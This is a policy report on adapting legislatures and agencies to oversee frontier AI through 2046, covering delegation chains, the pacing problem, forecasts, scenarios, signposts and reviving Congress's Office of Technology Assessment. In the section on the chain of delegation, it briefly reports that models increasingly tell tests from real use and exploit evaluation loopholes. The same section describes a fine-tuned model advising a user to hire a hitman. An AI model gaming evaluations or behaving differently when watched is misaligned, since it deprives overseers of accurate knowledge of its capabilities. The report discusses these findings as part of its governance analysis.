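# Adapting democratic institutions to oversee increasingly capable AI, 2026 to 2046

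## What democratic oversight of AI consists of

Democratic oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of elected bodies, and of the officials who answer to them, to learn what the developers and users of AI do, to judge it, and to change it. Elected bodies such as the United States Congress, the European Parliament and the UK Parliament pass the laws under which ministers and regulators act. They are most concerned with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and perform many other tasks. A small number of private companies build the most capable of these models. Governments buy them, regulate them to varying degrees, and have begun to use them in their own work. The problem for 2026 to 2046 is how public institutions can change so that elected government still controls this technology, whether it advances slowly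 or very fast.

Much of the democratic oversight of AI is ordinary parliamentary work. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, described this work shortly before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Members of parliament can write duties for developers into law, such as licensing or independent audits. They can summon company executives, request records and cross-examine experts. They can use budget reviews to check that regulators have enough money to monitor AI, and they can raise constituents' concerns in a debate that specialists would otherwise dominate. The Foundation urged parliaments to do this, arguing that leaving safety measures to the industry "risks ceding democratic sovereignty". The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* similarly warns that unless someone works out how democratic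 regulation would operate in practice, the most likely result is government by corporate bodies, of which Facebook's "Supreme Court" for content disputes was an early example.

### Transformative AI and frontier developers

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and government about as much as industrialisation did. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, used the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who met this definition took it to mean something smaller. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The charts show a far larger change after the first industrial revolution than from the Black Death or the two world wars. In 2016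 Open Philanthropy put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10% or more, which Muehlhauser conceded was "very contentious".

Writers still use the term "transformative AI" loosely. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some mean a change like the one electricity brought, and others a change like the industrial revolution. The difference matters to anyone designing institutions, because governments dealt with electricity largely by adding regulators to a state that otherwise worked as before, whereas industrialisation changed what the state did and who could vote. Even for the larger sense, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds it far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to set off change on that scale. Institutions should plan for transformative AI as a possibility, not as an established forecast.

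A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines "frontier" from the government's perspective, as just beyond what the state can see. Legislators need a measurable threshold, so they use computing power, revenue or spending. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a 2026 Utah bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. The bill failed after the White House opposed it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same computing threshold. These thresholds are proxies for capability and become outdated. When Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national register of models in July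 2023, they set the starting threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, and expected officials to move it.

### The chain of delegation

Voters supervise AI companies indirectly. They elect legislators, legislators authorise ministers and agencies, and agencies rely on auditors, the companies themselves and, increasingly, AI systems.

Political scientists studied the upper part of this chain long before AI became an issue. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, analysed parliamentary government with agency theory, which deals with what happens when one party (the principal) has another (the agent) act on its behalf. A comparative study of 17 West European countries, also called *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, divides the chain into four stages: from voters to representatives, from parliament to the prime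 minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. For AI the chain has to run further:

voters → legislature → ministers and agencies → auditors and developers → AI systems

Agency theory distinguishes the problem of a principal choosing a bad agent from the problem of a well-chosen agent behaving badly when nobody is watching. Strøm thought parliamentary government might be particularly well suited to the first problem but was less sure that it solved the second. The second problem matters more with AI developers, because no public body selected them.

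To keep an agent in check, a principal needs information about what the agent does, the competence to judge it, the power to act on that judgement, and a way to replace an agent who fails. If one is missing, the other three are much less useful.

Voters get information about legislators from campaigns, the press and the public record, and must understand enough of it to tell one candidate's position from another's. Voting gives legislators their power and lets voters replace them, but it gives voters little control over how legislators oversee AI. In the US congressional elections of November 2026, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Democrats won both chambers. Almost a month later, according to *November 2026 US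 Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), nobody had settled whether a new select committee, a joint committee or the existing committees would lead on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions. This rivalry was already delaying the design of the oversight that voters had asked for. A deeper difficulty, raised in the Knight Institute essay, is that AI systems help to shape what people see and want, so the preferences that voters pass to their representatives may be partly a product of the systems under scrutiny.

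A legislature learns about the executive through reports, hearings and audits, and relies on its staff and advisers to interpret them. It acts through statutes and the budget. A parliament can also remove a government by withdrawing its confidence, while the US Congress has impeachment, which is used much more rarely. In the dispute over American state AI laws, the legislature's control over the executive weakened. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December the president signed an executive order that assigned a team of Justice Department lawyers to contest state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI rules counted as "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A defender of the order can reply that voters elect the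 president too. Still, the Senate had only rejected a proposal, and Congress had not enacted a national policy of its own, so the executive remained free to pursue one.

The information that developers pass to agencies is probably the weakest in the chain. An agency needs records and access to models, engineers who can interpret them, legal authority to impose changes, and the power to revoke a licence or dismiss an auditor. Hadfield observes that the United States requires registration for cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings, but not for AI models. A researcher can buy a car and take it apart, but trade secrets and confidentiality agreements protect the methods behind the most advanced models, and outside laboratories cannot afford to reproduce them. Governments therefore rely largely on what the companies choose to disclose.

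In the last link, the agent is a machine. Developers need tests that reveal how a system will behave, people who can interpret the results, controls that work while the system is running, and the ability to withdraw or retrain it. Even the developer's knowledge of the system is incomplete, because no programmer wrote the rules that the model follows. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers further trained a publicly available model on examples of insecure computer code. The model then produced insecure code, as expected, but also advised a user unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. Testing has also become harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

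When a public agency uses an AI system, its staff may fail to act on the output even when the system works well. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that tested a fraud-detection system. The system correctly flagged fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist, but follow-up was slow and inconsistent because the department had no clear procedure for tracking the flags and acting on them.

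### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast the rules and institutions that govern it change. This gap can leave a technology under rules that no longer fit it, or under no rules at all. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) attributes the gap to three causes: innovations that build on one another as computing power grows, a public that adopts new tools quickly and soon expects better ones, and governments that have become less able to adapt.

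Test results show how quickly AI systems have improved. Bullock and colleagues report that the best score on MATH, a set of competition-level mathematics problems, rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 84.3% in 2023. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching a silver medallist, and in 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal standard. Bengio and colleagues report on tasks closer to ordinary work. In early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Developers have since released stronger models, so the limit in late 2026 is at least half an hour.

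The European Union's AI Act shows how such a pace affects legislation. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 on the model of product safety law, with duties that depended on how people would use a system. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the bill was still being negotiated, and legislators had to add requirements for general-purpose models late in the process. American legislators have been active but slow. State legislatures considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry association's count reported by Broadband Breakfast. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind the failed bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws by saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI", as quoted by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

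Test scores overstate the gap in one respect, because much of what a government must oversee is the use of AI, which spreads more slowly than capabilities advance. Bullock and colleagues list old computer systems, shortages of skilled staff and public distrust among the causes of delay. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged", since models do well on some hard problems but fail to count the objects in a picture. A regulator may have years before a new capability changes how hospitals are run, for example, but may not have that time when the danger comes from the model itself, such as one that helps people attack computer networks.

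Moving faster would solve only part of the problem, because early rules rest on poor knowledge. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who argued in 1980 that too little is known about a new technology's harm to justify controlling it while that is still easy, and that by the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this difficulty to social as much as technical causes. A new technology's effects depend on how people build it into products and adjust their lives to it, which nobody can observe in advance. By the time the effects are visible, companies, workers and customers have an interest in keeping things as they are.

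Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem in AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

The dilemma is much more binding for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews several decades of experience and rejects the fatalistic reading. Regulators managed pollution from new technologies fairly well where the chemistry of the harm was familiar. They also did well with civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power. Knowledge of rare accidents was poor in both fields, but control was strong because there were few facilities or highly standardised designs, competent operators, layers of redundant safety equipment, and hardly any political opposition to strict safety rules as such. The article puts AI in a harder group,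 weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many different activities and a rule can easily apply to the wrong ones.

That judgement predates large language models, and part of it needs revising. Only a few companies, with very large computing facilities, train frontier models. This looks more like the nuclear case and gives governments a place to apply control early. But the comparison no longer holds once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then copy and adapt the model. There is also far less agreement on strict rules for AI than on strict rules for reactors.

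### Who holds power over frontier AI in late 2026

The three jurisdictions below have placed their powers at different points in the chain.

| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make binding rules | Congress, which has no comprehensive AI statute in force; state legislatures, several of which have acted | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Parliament, which has passed no statute specific to frontier developers |
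| Require information | Congressional committees, by subpoena; state authorities where state law provides for it | The Commission, through its AI Office | Parliamentary committees, by summons |
| Test models | A centre in the Commerce Department, by agreement with developers | The AI Office, or experts it appoints | The AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | No federal agency under a dedicated AI statute | The Commission | No body with a general power; existing regulators act on particular uses |
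| Remove those who fail | Voters; Congress, by impeachment | European Parliament, by a censure that removes the whole Commission | House of Commons, by withdrawing confidence in the government |

The European Commission has the fullest powers over developers on paper, and it is also the least directly accountable to voters. They can remove it only through the European Parliament, which must dismiss all the commissioners or none. A British government answers to the Commons every week and could pass a frontier AI law quickly if it had a majority for one, but for now its technical institute depends on the companies' consent. In the United States the powers are scattered. From January 2027 the Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House, and Crowell & Moring expect this to make the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain.

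### Why speed works against control

The pacing problem pushes governments to delegate. A legislature that cannot revise a technical threshold every year can let an agency do it. An agency that cannot hire enough engineers can rely on outside auditors, and auditors who cannot read everything a model produces can have another model read it. Each step may be sensible on its own, but each lengthens the chain of delegation or gives more discretion to someone further down it. As a result, elected bodies know less about what happens at the bottom and have less control over it.

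A legislature that refuses to delegate also loses control. If it reserves every technical decision for itself, its rules will stop fitting the technology, and companies will decide whatever the rules don't cover. Bullock and colleagues fear two outcomes: a state that uses powerful AI to watch and direct its citizens, or a state so much weaker than the private holders of AI that it can no longer govern them. Delegating to fast and capable agencies increases the first risk, while failing to build them increases the second.

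How much control a legislature gives up by delegating also depends on which powers it delegates. Under the register Hadfield proposes, officials would collect facts about each advanced model in confidence, developers would not have to meet a safety standard, and businesses could not buy an unregistered model. Officials could quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. Elected members lose little control when officials gather facts, which the members can use to write the next law. They lose more when officials can suspend a registration, because those officials then decide in practice how much risk the public should bear, and might have to do so within hours.

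## Choosing planning assumptions for fifteen to twenty years

Governments that design oversight institutions for 2041 to 2046 have to assume how capable AI will be by then, and forecasters disagree by decades about when it will reach a given level. Some think AI could do all office work before 2028, while the median expert on one large panel expects something comparable around 2050. A legislature cannot wait for them to agree, because setting up a regulator can take years. It can choose arrangements that stay useful whichever forecast is right, and decide in advance what evidence would lead it to change them.

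### What forecasters expect

Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most mental work at least as well as people do. Each group of forecasters defines it differently.

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give odds for AI that can automate all white-collar work. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, which makes them harder to use for a government deciding whether to slow it.

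*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists first estimated the chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. They then forecast the year of that agreement, assuming it happens. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, forecast when someone will announce the first "general AI system".

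*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers that covered two different targets. The report comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of it, and people directed and fact-checked the work.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
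| Metaculus users, October 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030; range March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), spring 2026 | AGI as the panel defined it | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI as the panel defined it | Median 2050, if before 2100; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
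| AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

Definitions account for part of the spread. The survey of AI researchers produced medians 69 years apart for different definitions, because full automation of labour also requires employers to use the machines. According to Sarma and colleagues, how a question is framed can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. They add that people in the same organisation reach very different conclusions from the same data.

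Even the cautious experts give planners reason to prepare. Their median forecasts were an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Together, these imply roughly a one in five chance of AGI by 2039, though multiplying a panel's medians does not reproduce any one expert's view. On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, and another 35% that it would be larger, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. Planners therefore cannot assume that adding regulators, which was largely enough for electricity, will be enough for AI.

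Forecasts also move quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of the project's forecasters moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 that quarter, and another moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A date that shifts by eighteen months in one quarter is a poor basis for designing an institution meant to last twenty years.

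Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected too little. AI experts also expected too little, though they were closer, and company leaders expected slightly too much. These results are a reason to distrust the slowest short-term forecasts, but they are much weaker evidence about 2046, because a forecaster who is right about next year's models can still be wrong about when progress will level off.

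### Normal technology or new legal infrastructure

A dispute about whether existing institutions can cope underlies the dates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and through institutions that adapt. Their strongest reason is that economic and social effects follow adoption, and hospitals, courts and firms adopt a technology only as fast as they can retrain staff, reorganise work and settle who is liable for mistakes. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly finds that governments can handle most present uses with established tools such as standards, audits and liability.

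Hadfield rejects the "normal technology" view. Her strongest reason is that ordinary regulation relies on knowledge that governments do not have about AI. A drug regulator can draw on established science to decide which risks to test for and how to read trial results. No comparable science predicts how a frontier model will behave, and AI companies hold most of what is known. The comparison with electricity also partly supports her, since governments regulate the electricity supply as well as the appliances that run on it.

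Her second argument is about AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. An agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online might sign supply contracts, hire people and set prices. A supplier with a grievance would need to know whom to sue. Companies must register a name and a legal address for this purpose, but no such rule covers agents.

Hadfield can be right about models even if much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case about the economy is also right. Her argument about agents depends on AI developing as its builders expect, but her case for registering frontier models depends only on how little is known now. She presents the register as a way to find out how serious the risks are, so a legislature that expects hospitals to change slowly could still adopt it.

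The two views conflict more sharply over AI that speeds up AI research. Slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection if AI developers are the first adopters, and in November 2026 the evidence was mixed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4%.

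In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. He found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the AI's favour for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts implied. He complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report, so the public cannot check it. His own figures don't show how much AI speeds up research, since researchers might work much faster with AI that finishes many short tasks.

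### How far AI moves while a law is in progress

The time horizons of AI models give a rough measure of the pacing problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Growth has since been faster, and early in 2026 two forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months. If an institution takes *d* months to act and the horizon doubles every *T* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) before the institution acts.

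| Institutional delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month review | 1.5 doublings (2.8 times) | 0.9 doublings (1.8 times) |
| Two-year review | 6 doublings (64 times) | 3.4 doublings (about 11 times) |
| EU AI Act, from proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024 (40 months) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 5.7 doublings (about 50 times) |

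The seven-month rate fits the years in which the European Union negotiated the AI Act, so 50 times is the better estimate of growth during the negotiations. If a law took equally long at the recent pace, growth would be about 1,000 times. Revising the Act may also be slow. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* predicts that the Act will be difficult to amend and warns that it could lock institutions into a course that AI does not follow.

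How fast a law becomes outdated depends on what it requires, not only on how fast the horizon grows. A duty to report serious accidents could remain useful after the horizon has doubled ten times, while a threshold in computing power could need changing after one or two doublings.

The time horizon is also an imperfect measure of capability. Its tasks come mainly from software and must be ones a computer can mark right or wrong, so they leave out much of the disorder of real work. Naam notes that METR bases task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Estimates derived from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his figure for Google. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

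In August the AI Futures Project, which had based its forecasts on this measure, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long the horizon would have to be for a company to do without human programmers, or even whether any finite horizon would be long enough. Regulators face a further difficulty, because a long horizon in programming is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a weapon or mislead voters.

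The trend cannot sensibly be extended over twenty years. At one doubling every seven months, a one-hour horizon in 2026 would grow to more than two million years of continuous work by 2046, and no task that long exists to test a model on. Growth has depended on rapidly rising spending on chips and electricity, which cannot multiply indefinitely, though AI that automates research could speed growth up for a time. Government action would also change the pace, so the forecast depends partly on the institutions being designed.

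### Three scenarios in place of one forecast

Planners can instead test each institution against several futures. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes arrangements that governments could use whether AI progress slows, continues at roughly its present rate or accelerates. He draws on scenarios to 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD declined to assign the scenarios probabilities and found too little evidence to rule any out. Planners can extend the same three cases to 2046, with less confidence.

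If progress slows, the models of 2046 might be only moderately better than those of 2026. Change would then come mostly from wider use, and existing regulators of medicine, finance and employment would handle most of the oversight. The main mistake would be having built an expensive agency with little to do, or having imposed rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

Steady AI progress would be difficult for legislatures because each new parliament would face a noticeably different technology from the one its predecessor legislated for. The ability to revise rules would therefore matter more than getting them right the first time.

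In the accelerating case, AI takes over most AI research within a few years, and one or two companies might make highly consequential decisions within a few months. An institution due to open in 2041 would be too late. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He argues that a good plan must not need more time than that, but must also still work if events take longer.

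Hadfield's register works fairly well in all three cases. If progress slows, it imposes little burden, because developers report facts that they ought to know anyway. If progress is steady, officials can use it to see what each generation of models can do. If progress accelerates, they can act quickly by suspending a registration. But her proposal covers models that developers want to deploy in the national market, and in the accelerating case the most important systems could be doing research inside the company that built them. The register would have to include those systems to be of much use.

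Independent testing and technical staff in government are also useful across the scenarios. Waiting for clear evidence of harm works only if progress is slow, and writing a detailed safety standard into statute suits a technology that is no longer changing.

One weakness of this method is that choices acceptable to everyone in every scenario may be too weak for the worst one. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested, and Xavier has not tested his framework either. The choice of scenarios can also determine the result. The Centre for Future Generations wrote ten scenarios and found rapid transformation in all of them, whatever capabilities it assumed. That is a useful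 warning about the slow case, but a planner who relied only on those ten would struggle to tell which new institutions might prove unnecessary.

Defence planners prepare for an attack that is plausible and would be very damaging without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues use this example to answer the concern that a scenario without a probability can seem to justify any amount of spending. Legislators still have to decide how much to spend, and two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably disagree because they weigh the risks differently. This is a political judgement, which is a reason for elected members to make it openly instead of leaving it to forecasters.

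Better forecasting would help most if it showed what a policy would change. A minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a new law would reduce that chance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, which are about what would follow if something else happened, and they did significantly worse.

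### Adaptive pathways and signposts

After using scenarios to choose its first steps, a government can use adaptive pathways to decide when to take the next ones. The best-known precedent is the Delta Programme, the Dutch programme for flood protection and freshwater supply. For each measure, such as a storm barrier, planners estimate what conditions would make it inadequate, what could replace it, and how long the replacement would take to build. This lets them plan without committing to one forecast of sea level in 2100. They favour early measures that keep later ones possible, for example by leaving land free beside a dyke. A commissioner reports progress to parliament every year, and the government reviews the main strategies every six years.

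Such a plan depends on signposts, which are observable events or measurements chosen in advance to trigger a review or change of an institution's rules. A signpost has to come early enough to leave time to act. Suppose a barrier can withstand 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, its replacement takes twenty years to build, and the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year. Construction must start by the time the sea has risen 40 centimetres, because it will rise another 10 centimetres before the replacement is finished.

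With exponential growth, the signpost has to come far earlier. If a government needs two years to pass and apply a new rule, and the time horizon doubles every four months, the government must start when the horizon is one sixty-fourth of the length it considers dangerous. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the government must start at about one eleventh of that length. A signpost at half the dangerous length would give only four to seven months' warning.

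A government could set its signposts very early and accept many false alarms. It could also shorten the delay by enacting the response beforehand. Xavier recommends "if-then" triggers, under which a stated capability or pattern of incidents automatically brings in stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Elected members would still make the decision, because they vote on the response before the emergency. But, as in Collingridge's dilemma, they would be voting when they know least about what the emergency will be.

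AI differs from sea level in other ways too. Public tide gauges measure the sea in agreed units, whereas companies hold much of the evidence about AI and some models can distinguish tests from real use. Companies can also lobby against a threshold or reorganise to stay just below it. Dutch engineers can usually raise a dyke that proves too low, but a government cannot recall a model whose weights have spread across the internet.

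Sarma and colleagues suggest two signposts that would cast doubt on slower scenarios: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading work under human supervision may not count as automating it, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. A legislature that adopted the 50% signpost would have to define substantial automation and give someone outside the company the right to check the figure.

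Because any one measure can mislead, Sarma and colleagues recommend following several and matching each policy to the relevant evidence. Capability tests would guide security rules, and data on jobs and productivity would guide help for workers. If AI reached transformative capabilities in the late 2020s, they add, annual assessments would be too slow. Legislatures also need indicators of slow progress, such as several years in which AI's success on real tasks inside the leading companies barely improves. If one of these appears, members should consider repealing powers or reducing a regulator's budget, since otherwise reviews are likely only to add rules.

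## Giving the legislature its own experts and powers of inquiry

A legislature that adopts signposts needs people who can tell when AI has reached one. Few members can do this themselves. In September 2026 Axios reported that more than two dozen members of Congress and state governors had never or rarely used AI. An essay in The New Republic finds this less alarming than it sounds, since members also oversee NASA without having flown in space. The essay argues that Congress already receives plenty of advice, most of it from sources with a stake in the result, but has too few people of its own to sort it.

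Staff can analyse only the information they receive, and AI companies hold most of the important facts. The legislature therefore also needs a committee that understands AI and can compel answers. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and in early December 2026 it had no committee responsible for AI as a whole.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1960s with nuclear power, missiles and space flight. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took expert advice from scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to identify the good and bad effects of new technologies early.

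A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment. According to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the board appointed the director for up to six years and could issue subpoenas by majority vote. Executive agencies had to give the office any information it requested. The law barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so a revived office would probably need Congress to lift that ban before it could test AI models itself.

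Most studies began with a request from a committee chair, who could also ask on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. If the board approved, staff and contractors gathered evidence, consulted outside experts and interested groups, and sent a draft out for review. The final report set out Congress's options, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, without recommending any. The office produced about 750 publications, including short papers. Congress capped the office's permanent staff at 143 for most of its last decade. Including contractors, it had around 200 people in 1995 and a budget of $22 million, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact sheet office of technology assessment*.

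The New Republic describes a 1980 study of explosives by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A bill would have required manufacturers to add chemical markers, called taggants, so that police could trace a bomb from its debris. Manufacturers told Congress that the markers were costly and would not work, while police and aviation officials had evidence and preferences of their own. The OTA found that taggants could help investigators but that there were serious doubts about their safety and cost. Congress sided with the manufacturers and did not require the markers, but it did not have to rely on the manufacturers' word.

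The office also helped Congress resist the executive. In 1983, the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors more widely to find officials who leaked secrets. The OTA concluded that the machines could measure stress but could not reliably show whether lying had caused it. Congress then temporarily blocked the expansion.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising a smaller government, and they began by cutting Congress's own staff. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), praised its professionals but argued that other agencies did the same work. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it, so Congress could reopen the OTA by funding it again.

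Critics had complained for years that the office was slow, and of their criticisms this one holds up best. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that a report could take 18 months or more, partly because of thorough peer review. In 18 months, the time horizon of AI models would grow about sixfold at the slower of the doubling rates used above and more than twentyfold at the faster. A report on what models can do would therefore be out of date when it was published, though a report on who should be liable for an AI agent's contracts might still be current.

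The charge of bias is harder to judge. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the OTA's independence but accused one of its divisions of setting out to discredit Reagan's planned missile defence. The OTA's director chose three analysts to review the office's missile defence study, and they told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, thought the office had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed. Democrats controlled the House from the office's founding until 1995, which made many Republicans suspicious of its work regardless of quality.

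Defenders cite a 1990 survey in which half of congressional staff found the OTA very useful and none found it useless. They also cite a 1993 study by two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, which found that members of both parties considered it highly credible. This is good evidence that the office did useful work, but its reputation did not prevent its closure in 1995. An AI office would also risk closure if its findings embarrassed a president with strong views on AI.

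The argument about duplication looks weaker in hindsight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, was one of the bodies supposed to take over the work. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

### The bill to revive it, and the alternatives

On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced H.R. 10946, which would reopen the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the office would produce formal assessments and give quicker answers to technical questions. A board from both parties would set priorities for the assessments and approve the major studies. Any member or committee could ask a technical question without the board's approval, and the office would have to answer within 14 calendar days.

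The office would also watch for important new technologies. It could appoint scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. The board would try to balance the assessments requested by each party, and the director would publish yearly figures on this. Those figures could show whether the office spent more time on one party's requests, but not whether its conclusions were fair.

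The bill addresses the complaint about slowness but sets no budget. The most recent request was for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025), three of the bill's sponsors, wrote to colleagues that the House Appropriations Committee had approved the same sum for fiscal year 2020, but the final law left it out. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* puts the OTA's last full budget at about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million.

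At the OTA's cost per person, adjusted for inflation, $6 million would pay for about 27 people. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked one question a year, and each answer took one analyst the full two weeks, the questions would occupy all 27 people for about forty weeks, leaving little time for horizon scanning or long studies. Many answers would take less time, but some members would ask far more than one.

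Congress could instead build on the GAO, which set up a science and technology team of 49 staff in 2019 and has since expanded it to more than 100. The *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, proposes to write that team into law. The commission has also drafted the Tech CONNECT Act. Its *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a congressional science adviser whose office would be a central source of technical help. An earlier study by the National Academy of Public Administration, summarised by the American Institute of Physics, found a "modest gap" in helping members find leading experts. Its interviewees wanted a standing list to call on.

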